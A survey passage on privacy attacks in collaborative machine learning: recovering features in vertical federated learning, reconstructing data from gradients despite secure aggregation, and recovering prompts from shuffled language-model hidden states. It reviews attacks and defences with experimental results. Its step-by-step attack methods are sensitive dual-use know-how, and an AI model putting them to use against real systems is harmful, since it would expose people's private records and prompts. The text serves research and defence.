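Companies can also train a neural network by splitting its first layer between them. *Feature Reconstruction Attacks and Countermeasures of DNN Training in Vertical Federated Learning*, by Ye, Jiang and colleagues, considers a setting in which the shop computes its part of each first-layer pre-activation and sends it to the bank in plaintext. The bank runs the rest of the network but does not know the shop's weights.

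Ye and colleagues first prove that the bank cannot recover features that may take any value, even if it cheats. Like Hu and colleagues, they use rotations in their argument. But rotating a column of zeros and ones nearly always produces other numbers, so a bank that knows a feature is yes-or-no can rule out most of the alternatives.

Suppose the shop has two features for four customers. The first shows whether they hold a loyalty card, (1, 0, 1, 1), and the second is their number of purchases, (3, 5, 2, 7). For a neuron with weights 2 and 1, the bank receives (5, 5, 4, 9). For another with weights 1 and 1, it receives (4, 5, 3, 8). Subtracting the second list from the first gives (1, 0, 1, 1), which is the loyalty card column. The bank can find this column without knowing the weights by looking for a combination of the lists that contains only zeros and ones. It would still have to work out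 what the column represents.

Finding such a combination is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. Ye and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method would also solve Exact Cover, the hard problem of choosing sets that together contain every item exactly once. But the difficulty depends on how many features the shop has, not how many customers. With *d* features, the bank has to test about 2<sup>*d*</sup> possibilities, which is 4,096 for 12 features but about a billion for 30.

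In experiments on six datasets with 6 to 12 features at the shop, Ye and colleagues recovered every yes-or-no feature with 100% accuracy. One dataset recorded the symptoms of 5,434 people tested for COVID-19, and another included the gender of 30,000 credit card customers. The bank followed the protocol throughout. The NP-hardness result therefore does not protect a company that contributes a dozen features, though it may protect one that contributes hundreds. The attack also fails if the shop computes two or more layers before sending anything, because the values it sends are then no longer linear combinations of its features.

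### What prediction scores reveal

After training, the companies use the model together to make predictions, and the bank usually sees the result. Suppose a new customer's probability of default is 0.8. Reversing the sigmoid function gives a score of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. If the bank's part of the score is 0.386, the shop's part must be about 1. If the shop has a single feature and the bank knows that its weight is 0.25, the customer's value for that feature is about 4.

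A prediction over *c* classes gives *c* − 1 equations of this kind, so a model with many classes can expose several features at once. This leak comes from the permitted output, so encrypting every intermediate value would not stop it.

Luo and colleagues studied such attacks in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020). According to Ye and colleagues' summary, the attacker solves equations for linear models, uses the paths consistent with a prediction for decision trees, and trains a generative network to estimate the missing features for more complex models. All three attacks require the attacker to know the whole model, including its partner's weights. Ye and colleagues consider this unrealistic because a company normally keeps its weights private.

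Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction*, relaxed this assumption with an attack that also works when the attacker does not know its partner's weights. The attack needs some example records that include the partner's features, which a bank might have if some customers had given it the same information they gave the shop. Li and colleagues' attacks on FATE recovered the partner's weights from the unencrypted partial scores, which suggests another way to meet Luo and colleagues' assumption.

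### Replies and their costs

The simplest defense is to use larger batches, so that there are more residuals than equations. Weng and colleagues recommend combining this with a lower learning rate, although doing so increases communication and slows training. Larger batches protect against a company that follows the protocol, but Hu and colleagues showed that a dishonest one can pack extra random features into the ciphertexts it sends for decryption. With typical encryption settings, this gives the company at least 31 times as many equations, so one with 20 features could solve for the residuals of a batch of 620 customers.

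Tan and colleagues instead had the bank add random noise to each residual and send it to the shop unencrypted, which cut training time on the breast cancer data from 554 seconds to 3.5. They chose the noise so that each training round satisfies ε-differential privacy for the residuals. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting models.

| Dataset | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
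| Breast cancer | 97.37% | 94.74% | 92.10% | 87.72% |
| Handwritten digits (odd or even) | 91.11% | 90.83% | 89.17% | 77.50% |
| Census income | 82.69% | 82.06% | 80.89% | 71.35% |
| Consumer credit | 85.56% | 85.54% | 82.77% | 77.44% |

Tan and colleagues emphasise that the loss is small when ε is 10, but they did not measure how many labels the shop could still infer. If the weights start at zero, every residual in the first step is 0.5 or −0.5, and the noise at ε = 10 changes its sign only about 4% of the time, so the shop could infer about 96% of the labels. At ε = 1 it would still be right about 61% of the time, and it would receive another noisy residual for the same customer in each later pass. Only ε = 0.1 brings the first guess close to chance, and it lowers accuracy by 8 to 14 percentage points.

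Hu and colleagues added noise to the partial results before encryption. On the digit task, guesses based on the signs became no better than chance, while the model's accuracy stayed above 90%. But telling a zero from a one is an easy task that tolerates a lot of noise. Hu and colleagues make no formal claim that their method is differentially private.

Tan and colleagues' other method loses no accuracy. The bank adds extra customers to each batch and gives them encrypted residuals of zero, which leave the gradient unchanged. The shop cannot tell which customers are real, and the larger batch leaves it with too few equations. Training took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as with the ordinary encrypted protocol. The protection depends on the shop being unable to try every selection of real customers. In the test on consumer credit data, the enlarged batch had only 15 customers, so there were 32,768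 selections. The shop also sends its partial inner products to the bank in plaintext, so the protocol protects the bank's labels but not the shop's features.

In tests by Ye and colleagues, adding noise did not reliably protect yes-or-no features. On a dataset of forest types, the strongest noise they tried reduced the model's accuracy from 95.3% to 77.8%, but the attacker still got 67.4% of the entries right on average, and far more in some runs. Ye and colleagues suggest adding random yes-or-no columns as decoys for the attacker to find instead of the real ones. One or two decoys were not enough, because an attacker who looked only at customers with the same decoy values still recovered at least 90% of the real entries.

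They therefore recommend using enough decoys that hardly any two customers share the same combination, such as 16 decoys for 41,188 customers. With the recommended number, accuracy rose slightly on one of the six datasets and fell by at most 3 percentage points on the others, while training took about 10% longer. They use a counting argument to argue that this many decoys would defeat the adapted attack, but do not report testing the attack against them.

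*HashVFL*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, has each company send only the signs of its outputs, as a list of 1s and −1s. The recipient then gets an inequality for each output instead of an equation, as it would from a zero after ReLU. Qiu and colleagues adjust the outputs so that, for each one, about half the customers in a batch get a 1 and the rest get a −1, which makes each sign as informative as possible for the model. They report that the model still performs well. They also keep the lists short, because every extra sign narrows down the possible inputs a little more.

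The other defenses limit what a company can infer from a revealed value, but the companies could also keep the value hidden. Hu and colleagues note that secret sharing would leave each company with only a random-looking share of the gradient throughout training, so neither would have any equations to solve. The weights would also have to stay in shares, since a company that saw its weights before and after a step could subtract them to get the gradient. If several companies combine their first-layer results securely but show the bank the total, Ye and colleagues' attack still works. The bank then has to search over all the companies' features together, which is slower but still feasible if they have only a few dozen in all.

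## Reconstruction experiments on shared gradients and their sums

In ordinary federated learning, the participants hold records of different people, and each sends its gradient to a coordinating server. This gradient is an intermediate value of training, and a server that receives it in plaintext can sometimes reconstruct the records. Many systems therefore use *secure aggregation*, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the participants' gradients, although the server still receives a new sum in every round.

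### How a gradient carries its input

An adversary can recover a single record from a fully connected layer by dividing one gradient by another. Suppose a client trains the two-neuron network from the first section on the input *x* = (3, 1, 2), and each neuron has a bias, an added constant that starts at zero. Let δ be the rate at which the model's error changes with the first neuron's pre-activation, and suppose it is 0.5. The bias is added to the pre-activation, so its gradient is also δ. Each weight multiplies an input entry, so the gradient for the weights is δ*x*, or 0.5 × (3, 1, 2) = (1.5, 0.5, 1). Dividing this by the bias gradient gives the input, (3, 1, 2).

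The adversary learns much less from the second neuron. Its pre-activation is −3, which ReLU replaces with zero, so a small change in its weights does not affect the error and its gradient is zero.

Suppose the client adds the gradient of a second record, (4, 3, 0), which gives both neurons a positive pre-activation. This record's δ is 0.25 for the first neuron and 2 for the second.

| Neuron | Summed weight gradient | Summed bias gradient | Result of dividing |
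|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2.5, 1.25, 1) | 0.75 | (3.33, 1.67, 1.33) |
| Second | (8, 6, 0) | 2 | (4, 3, 0) |

In the summed gradient, the first neuron gives only a weighted average of the two records. The second neuron still gives one record exactly, because the other record contributed nothing to that neuron's gradient. Summing gradients therefore hides a record only at neurons where other records also contribute.

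### From early demonstrations to current networks

Division does not work on the convolutional layers that many image networks start with. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) introduced a more general attack, now called gradient inversion. The server guesses an input, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the one it received. The paper's public code targeted simple networks such as LeNet. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues reconstructed larger images from deeper networks, partly by favouring images in which neighbouring pixels are similar.

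Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested whether such attacks still work on current image networks. Their server follows the protocol but has nearly every other advantage. It has the gradient of a single image and the correct label, and it does not have to deal with dropout, the random disabling of neurons during training. The table shows results for five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. SSIM measures similarity and equals 1 for identical images.

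| Network | SSIM | What the reconstruction showed |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.387 | Some coarse structure and colour |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.343 | Weak traces of colour |
| SwinV2-T | 0.338 | Weak traces of colour |
| MaxViT-T | 0.214 | Almost entirely noise |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.017 | Almost entirely noise |

The attack also failed on three object detectors under normal training. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when clients computed gradients with fixed normalisation statistics. In normal training, its normalisation layers instead rescale values using statistics of the current batch, which makes the gradient depend on the input in a more complicated way. Small design choices also mattered, as the attack succeeded on a ResNet18 that normalises before each convolution but failed on an equally large one that normalises afterwards.

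An attack may fail only because the attacker searched badly, so Valadi and colleagues first strengthened the attack. Clients often share running averages of their normalisation statistics, which by default combine 90% of the old value with 10% of the new one. If an average moves from 2.0 to 2.1, the server can calculate that the client's own value was 3.0. Using these exact values raised the SSIM on the vulnerable ResNet18 from 0.030 to 0.054.

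They also moved step by step from random noise towards the true image and checked whether each step improved the match between gradients more than random steps of the same size. For the three detectors, a random step improved the match more 88% to 97% of the time. The gradient match would therefore give little guidance to a search that starts from noise.

Several of the researchers work for Scaleout Systems, which develops federated learning software, so they have an interest in reassuring results. Their tests are detailed enough to be convincing for the settings they cover, but exclude attackers with a model of what the private images are likely to look like. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) improves an attack that uses an image generator and applies it to vision transformers that clients fine-tune by training a small set of added weights. With four images per batch, the typical pixel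 error fell from about 25% of the brightness range to 9%, though the improvement was smaller with 16 or 32 images. A network that resists a search from random noise may therefore still be vulnerable to a better-informed attacker.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) finds that reconstruction is harder with larger batches, higher-resolution images, a well-trained model, or several images with the same label. In the last two cases, different images produce similar gradients, so it is harder to tell from the gradient which image the client used. *CENSOR* (2025) accordingly treats a batch of one image early in training as the easiest target, and notes that some clients in federated learning have only one or a few records.

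Clients also often train for several steps before sending an update, which makes reconstructions less accurate. In *Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021), the best reconstruction from the gradient of one image had a typical pixel error of about 1.5%. The error was about 16% when the client made four passes over 64 images before sending its update, although that test used a different attack.

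Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project was not extended. The model used tables of patient data, so the negative results on images do not show whether the authority was right.

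### How secure aggregation hides individual gradients

With secure aggregation, the server never sees a single client's gradient, so there is no need to judge how vulnerable each network is. In the best-known design, published by Bonawitz and colleagues in 2017, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one client adds to its gradient and the other subtracts from its own. Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 4, 7 and 5 for one gradient entry, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. A and B share the mask 30, A and C share 12, and B and C share 55.

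- A sends 4 + 30 + 12 = 46.
- B sends 7 − 30 + 55 = 32.
- C sends 5 − 12 − 55 = −62, which wraps to 38.

The three messages add up to 116, which wraps to 16, the correct sum. The protocol also uses other masks so that the server can still compute the sum if a client disconnects.

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) formally states that the masked messages give the server no information about individual updates beyond their sum and whatever colluding clients already know. Most secure aggregation protocols assume an honest-but-curious server. Because the server is allowed to learn the sum, if every client except one colludes with it, they can subtract their own updates from the sum and obtain the remaining client's update.

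The masks do protect individual messages. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) tested *membership inference*, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in a client's training data. On CIFAR-10, the share of records identified as members that really were members fell from as much as 70% to about 50% when the attacker saw only a client's masked message. The test did not measure what the sum reveals.

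### What a single sum reveals

Reconstruction gets much harder as the sum includes more clients. Lam and colleagues gave each client one image and tried to recover an image from the summed gradient. The typical pixel error rose from 1.5% with one client to about 11% with two, 20% with four and 50% with 32.

Elkordy and colleagues studied the leak more generally, using *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If *N* clients each use *B* records, they prove under certain assumptions that one sum reveals at most

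*Cd*\*/((*N* − 1)*B*) + (*d*\*/2) log(*N*/(*N* − 1))

about one client's update. Here *d*\* is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, and *C* is a constant. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, but larger batches reduce only the first. The proof assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and one of its other conditions excludes networks with ReLU.

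Elkordy and colleagues estimated the leak experimentally. With 32 images per batch and more than 20 clients, a sum revealed less than 5% of the information in a client's batch on CIFAR-10 and less than 2% on MNIST. They estimate that a CIFAR-10 image contains 1,403 bits, so 5% of a 32-image batch would be about 2,245 bits, which is more than one whole image. The percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether anyone could extract an image. The leak also grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

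Even when the server cannot reconstruct anything, the sum may reveal that someone's record was in the data. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026), on joint analysis by several institutions, notes that secure aggregation does not limit what the released result reveals about a donor. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a consortium of pharmaceutical companies that accepted a similar risk. A participant may learn that some company used a particular training sample, but cannot tell which company as long as all of them take part in every round.

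Adding noise to the sum can provide differential privacy, but whom it protects against depends on who adds it. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), secure aggregation gives the server exact totals, and the noise is added afterwards. This protects the data from people who see later results but not from a curious server. Clients can protect against the server by each adding a little noise before masking their updates. Elkordy and colleagues note that the clients then need less noise than they would without secure aggregation.

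### Comparing rounds

The consortium's condition that everyone takes part in every round matters because the server could otherwise compare sums from different groups of clients. Suppose the server sees the sum 16 from A, B and C, and then the sum 11 from A and B alone. If A's and B's values have not changed, C's value must be 5. Over many rounds, the sums form a system of linear equations in the clients' updates.

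With enough rounds, a server that knows which clients took part in each one can solve for their individual updates from the sums. Lam and colleagues studied a server that lacks this record but has usage statistics showing how many times each client took part in each block of ten rounds. Their method uses these counts and the sums to work out who took part in each round, then separates the updates. In their main experiments, the server keeps the model fixed so that each client's update stays nearly the same. This changes the training process, so the server is not purely honest-but-curious.

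They also tested a passive server that lets the model change normally. The table shows how much of the attendance record each server recovered for 100 clients over 200 rounds. About 10 clients took part in each round, and each client had 64 images in batches of 16.

| Passes over the data before sending | Server keeps the model fixed | Passive server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
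| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 35% |
| 16 | 100% | 0% |

This comparison favored the passive server, because the clients' learning rate was a tenth of the rate in the other test. At the higher rate, the passive attack usually failed. A passive server that compares rounds is therefore a risk when updates change slowly, as they may near the end of training, but a much smaller one when clients train heavily between rounds.

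Random noise in the updates does not necessarily prevent the attack. In simulations with a fixed model, Lam and colleagues could offset more noise by using more entries of each update, and updates from real networks have many entries. An attacker also may not need complete updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that separating only certain features of the updates gave more accurate membership inference than separating the whole updates.

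*Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) proposes choosing participants so that the server can never isolate one client's update, however many rounds it compares. For example, if clients A and B always take part together, subtracting sums can reveal only their combined update. The guaranteed minimum is two clients per sum, far fewer than the 20 or more in the experiments where a sum revealed little.

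### Knowing which entries are non-zero

Large models have millions of gradient entries, so clients often save bandwidth by sending only the largest 1% or so, along with their positions. Secure aggregation can hide the values but leave the positions visible, and the positions reveal something about the training data because different kinds of data change different weights.

Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2022), in *OLIVE*, studied a server that adds up gradients inside trusted hardware. The hardware hides the gradients but not which memory locations the program uses, so an honest-but-curious server can see the positions of the gradient entries each client sends. The server also has public images covering all the labels and uses them to learn which positions are typical of each label. In one test, every client had images with 2 of the 100 labels in CIFAR-100 and sent the largest 1.25% of its gradient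 entries. The server identified the labels with about 90% accuracy or better. To prevent this, Kato and colleagues designed an aggregation method whose memory access pattern does not depend on the data, and which takes a few seconds for a million entries.

Positions can also help a server separate the clients' values, since they show who contributed to each entry of the sum. Sami and Güler (2024), in *Secure Gradient Aggregation With Sparsification for Resource-Limited Federated Learning*, recovered images close to the originals from sums over hundreds of rounds, although each client sent only 1% of its entries. The experiment used only five clients with one image each, and the server froze the model throughout. Sami and Güler call this server honest-but-curious, but a server that only observes would have to wait until the model had almost stopped changing.

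The attack failed when the server did not know the positions, so Sami and Güler designed a protocol that hides them. It reduces traffic during training by up to 22.5 times compared with ordinary secure aggregation, but clients must exchange much more data beforehand. By their formula, with 100 clients, a million weights and 1% of entries sent, each client must send about 50 billion numbers in advance for every round. *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) hides positions with secret permutations and also requires more preparation as the gradient grows. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) likewise encodes each update as its non-zero values and a permutation, and adds differential privacy.

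### Altered models and per-element thresholds

A malicious server can deliberately create revealing zeros. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021), the server sends clients altered models so that the sum exposes information about one client's data. The attack works with any number of clients, even with a perfect aggregation protocol, because the protocol adds up whatever the clients compute. A passive server cannot do this, so the benefits of larger groups measured above do not carry over to a server that alters the model.

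Zeros also occur naturally, as with the second neuron in the earlier example. If only one client has a non-zero value for an entry, that entry of the sum equals the client's value. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that reveals an entry of the sum only if at least *t* clients contributed a non-zero value to it. Clients put an extra mask on their non-zero entries, and a group of helper clients removes it only where enough clients contributed. The paper sketches a proof that this threshold holds even against a malicious server, within limits on collusion and dropout.

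With 256 users and the extra masks on 10% of the five million entries, the method added 1.6 seconds per round for a user and 6 seconds for the server, and increased users' traffic by 21%. With the masks on 40% of the entries, a user's computation took up to 6.4 times as long as in the original protocol.

The threshold also prevents the model from learning from entries that too few clients share. On handwritten digits, final accuracy changed by at most one percentage point when the clients had similar data. When each client had only two of the ten digits, accuracy fell by up to five points at thresholds of 20 and 30. The server still sees which entries each client changed, so the threshold would not stop it from inferring labels as Kato and colleagues did.

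## Recovery of prompts from language-model hidden states

During language-model inference, the private input is the prompt, and the intermediate values are the hidden states of its tokens. A party that receives these hidden states in plaintext can often recover the prompt word for word. Several systems shuffle the numbers first to prevent this, but shuffling protects the prompt far less than their designers expected.

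Other parties see hidden states in two main settings. In *split inference*, the user's device runs the first part of the model and sends the resulting hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. In hybrid protocols, the parties multiply matrices on secret shares but reveal the values at the non-linear functions to save time. In *CENTAUR*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran the small language model BERT-Base entirely on shares over a simulated long-distance network. One inference took 881 seconds, including 865 seconds to send 66 GB of data.

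### Three systems that shuffle hidden states

Yuan, Zhang and Li (2023), in *Secure Transformer Inference Protocol*, designed STIP for a company that develops a model but runs it on a rented cloud server. The company rearranges the rows and columns of its weight matrices in a secret order before giving them to the server. The user's device looks up the embedding of each token (the vector that represents it at the model's input), rearranges the entries in a matching order and sends them to the server.

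The server can compute with these numbers because matching shufflings cancel out. In the example from the first section, the input (3, 1, 2) and the weights (2, −1, 1) have an inner product of 7. If both are shuffled the same way, so that the user sends (2, 3, 1) and the server holds (1, 2, −1), the inner product is still 7. The server runs the model as usual, and the user undoes the final shuffling to read the answer.

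Luo and colleagues found that this cancellation also exposes data. During the attention step, which compares tokens with each other, STIP's server obtains some values in their original order. They applied an existing reconstruction method to unshuffled values from the first block of GPT-2 Large and recovered text with an average ROUGE-L score of 91%, which measures how much of one text appears in the right order in another. They recovered one sentence about London's World Heritage Sites perfectly except for its capital letters.

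Centaur computes the attention step on shares held by the developer and the cloud server. For each non-linear function, the developer sends its share to the cloud server, which then sees the shuffled values.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) designed PermLLM for a model provider and a user, with a helper that only prepares random numbers in advance. The two parties use secret shares to multiply matrices, and the user computes the non-linear functions on shuffled plaintext. Over a fast connection, PermLLM generated a token about every 3 seconds with ChatGLM-6B, which has 6 billion weights.

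| System | Who sees the shuffled values | What is shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| STIP | Cloud server | Entries within each token's vector |
| Centaur | Cloud server | Mainly entries within each token's vector |
| PermLLM, softmax and layer normalisation | User | Entries within each row, then the rows |
| PermLLM, element-wise functions such as GELU | User | All entries together |

All three groups argue that nobody could guess the right order. A vector of 1,280 entries has 1,280! possible orders, or about 2<sup>11,372</sup>. Zheng and colleagues calculate that even the smallest case in PermLLM has more than 2<sup>117</sup>, and that a vector of 4,096 entries has more than 2<sup>43,250</sup>.

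STIP and Centaur also rely on a statistical argument that an earlier system used, in *Towards Secure and Practical Machine Learning via Secret Sharing and Random Permutation* (2021). It measures leakage by *distance correlation*, which is 0 for two independent random vectors and 1 if one is just a rotated copy of the other. For an input *x* with *d* entries, a random *d* × *d* matrix *A*, a random shuffling π and a random list of *d* weights *B*, the argument uses the inequality

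E[Corr(*x*, *xA*π)] ≤ E[Corr(*x*, *xB*)],

where E stands for the average over the random choices. In other words, a shuffled vector is on average no more correlated with the input than a single weighted sum of the input's entries, which Yuan and colleagues consider safe to reveal. They measured a distance correlation of 0.14 for embeddings with 128 entries and 0.017 for embeddings with 8,192.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling cannot provide theoretical security, so they also tested it. The method that scored 91% on unshuffled values scored 6.4% on shuffled ones, close to the 3.9% it scored on random numbers.

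### Checking one token at a time

*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that a curious party can recover a prompt from permuted hidden states without guessing the permutation. Most current language models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. A party that knows the model's weights can compute the state that each possible first token would produce and see which one matches the state it received. It can then do the same for each later token in the prompt.

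Because the attack checks one position at a time, the work grows in proportion to the prompt's length. Gemma 2, one of the models Thomas and colleagues tested, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, so there are about 10<sup>270</sup> possible prompts of 50 tokens, but the attack needs at most 12.8 million attempts to find the right one. By trying likely tokens first, they needed only about 100 attempts per position on average, and typically recovered a 50-token prompt in around two minutes.

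The experiments used two open models, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 1,000 web texts that postdated the models' training data. The table shows the percentage of prompts recovered without error. The shuffled tests rearranged the entries within each token's vector and then the order of the tokens.

| Layer | Gemma, unshuffled | Llama, unshuffled | Gemma, shuffled | Llama, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
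| 1 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 98.4% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| 21 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.0% |
| 26 | 100% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 97.6% |

Even when recovery was not perfect, the attack usually recovered much of the prompt. In the unshuffled tests, most of the errors involved line breaks, hyphens or accidentally repeated words. To save time, the attack tried likely tokens first, and in these cases it accepted a wrong token too early. Searching the whole vocabulary would have avoided these errors but taken longer.

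The attack requires a left-to-right model with known weights. Graphics processors round numbers slightly differently from run to run, so an exact match is unlikely, and different prompts must produce clearly different states. Thomas and colleagues cut the prompts to 50 tokens to limit computation, but a few tests with more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

### Why the security arguments failed

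Shuffling changes the order of the numbers in a vector but not the numbers themselves. Suppose a model has only three tokens, with the following hidden states:

| Token | Hidden state | Same numbers in ascending order |
|---|---|---|
| yes | (2, 5, 1) | 1, 2, 5 |
| no | (4, 0, 3) | 0, 3, 4 |
| maybe | (1, 6, 1) | 1, 1, 6 |

A server that receives the shuffled vector (5, 1, 2) can identify the token as "yes" without working out how the user shuffled the vector. A longer vector has far more possible orders, but it also gives the server more numbers to recognise the token by. The number of possible orders therefore shows that the server cannot guess the shuffling, but not that it cannot identify the token.

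Shuffling the tokens' hidden-state vectors does little to protect the prompt. Only one vector comes from a token with nothing before it, so the server can look for that vector first. It can then look for the one that depends only on the first token and one other, and so on.

The designers knew about part of this problem. Yuan and colleagues mention that shuffling preserves the set of values, but thought STIP was safe because it shuffles embeddings rather than the original data. Zheng and colleagues recognised that an adversary could in theory try every possible input and compare the sets of values, but expected this to take exponential computing power. An adversary who checks one position at a time doesn't need that much computing power.

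Thomas and colleagues also explain why a low distance correlation does not make a value safe. The inequality compares a shuffled vector with a single weighted sum, but even one number can identify an input when the number of possible inputs is limited, as in the earlier example with yes-or-no entries. They think their attack might work on one random weighted sum of each hidden state, but they had not tried it.

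Distance correlation is also the wrong measure. Thomas and colleagues proved that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another even when only in the first pair can one variable be recovered from the other to within a chosen error. The inequality also concerns a single vector passing through a random linear map, averaged over many such maps. It does not cover a particular trained model, or how attention makes each hidden state depend on earlier tokens. The attack uses this dependence.

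Luo and colleagues tested shuffling with reconstruction methods made for values in their original order. The low reconstruction scores showed that shuffling defeats those methods, but an attacker could adapt to the shuffling.

### What this means for each system

Thomas and colleagues list PermLLM among the systems they broke, arguing that any party receiving its shuffled values could use the attack. But PermLLM sends those values to the user, who already knows the prompt, as Zheng and colleagues point out in their own security analysis. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, also conclude that PermLLM protects the prompt, even if the model is public. Its shuffling has to protect the provider's weights instead.

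STIP and Centaur are more exposed because the cloud server receives both the shuffled values and a shuffled copy of the model. (Thomas and colleagues say in one place that Centaur reveals the values to the developer, but in Luo and colleagues' protocol the cloud server sees them.) The server can run the shuffled model on candidate tokens once it has their embeddings, which STIP withholds. Thomas and colleagues argue that this is a small obstacle, since many models reuse the input embedding table in their last layer, and for other models the server could collect embeddings from repeated requests.

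STIP also shuffles the vocabulary in the last layer, so the server would not immediately know which token each embedding represents. *DeepInvert* (2026), a study of attacks on disguised hidden states, describes this as weak protection on its own, because an attacker can often identify embeddings by comparing them with public ones.

If the original weights are public, the server can use the easier method of comparing them with the shuffled weights to work out the secret order directly, as Belikov and Fedotov point out. Fine-tuning a public model changes its weights somewhat, so the comparison would be less exact. Yuan and colleagues built both services that inspired STIP by fine-tuning public models.

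Thomas and colleagues did not break unrestricted shuffling, in which any entry of any token's vector can move to any position. The server cannot tell which numbers belong to the same token, so it cannot check one token at a time. PermLLM can use this form of shuffling for element-wise functions. Softmax and layer normalisation are computed from all the numbers in a row together, so a system that used unrestricted shuffling everywhere would have to compute them some other way.

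### Deep layers

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested some designers' assumption that hidden states from deep layers are safe because the model has processed the text so heavily by then. The researchers ran four attacks on six language models, using medical questions and requests for help with code. From a middle layer of Llama-3, they recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100. The F1 score combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of the original tokens that the attacker found. An earlier method that Thomas and colleagues cite reached about 60 near the last layers of two other models.

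A score of 86.88 still means that many tokens are wrong or missing, but this prompt was about 80 times as long as those in the main tests by Thomas and colleagues. Dong and colleagues also relaxed the requirement that the attacker know the exact weights. One of their attacks targets a model derived from one the attacker can examine, and another trains a separate model to translate hidden states into text. None of the four defences they tried fully prevented recovery.

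*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason why taking hidden states from a deeper layer does not protect the prompt. It proves that in a left-to-right Transformer, two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the random choice of the model's starting weights.

The proof treats the distance between the final states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. Under the theorem's assumptions, this function is *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues show how to choose weights that separate any two prompts, which rules out the first case. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the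 two prompts the same final state. Training does not change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but almost never flattens it into a set with no volume.

The theorem assumes a limited prompt length, smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh, random starting weights from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover ReLU because it has a corner at zero. Someone could also deliberately make two prompts produce the same hidden state, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, is another exception because it can round different values to the same number.

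Nikolaou and colleagues made billions of comparisons between hidden states in six language models and found no collisions, which they defined as two states less than 10<sup>−6</sup> apart. The smallest distances they found were far larger than this threshold. In GPT-2 Small, the distances grew with depth, so deeper states were easier to tell apart.

On a real computer, though, the last token's hidden state cannot identify every long prompt. A state with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens, each token takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible prompts of 4,000 tokens than possible states, and some prompts must produce the same state. This limit has little effect on a server that sees the states of all the tokens, because each state then only has to identify one new token.

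### From a unique answer to a practical search

Nikolaou and colleagues also present a recovery algorithm, SIPIT, which checks one position at a time, much like the attack Thomas and colleagues had presented a few months earlier. Both need the hidden states of all the tokens at some layer. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the last token's state alone almost surely determines the prompt, but they leave open how to recover the prompt from it efficiently.

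Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, examined how hard the search is in practice. They start with an arbitrary embedding and adjust it gradually until the model produces a hidden state close to the target. They then look for real tokens with similar embeddings and run the model on each candidate to check whether it produces the target state. They tested this on the last layer of GPT-2 Small with 10-token prompts.

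| Most adjustments per token | Most candidates per token | Prompts recovered exactly | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

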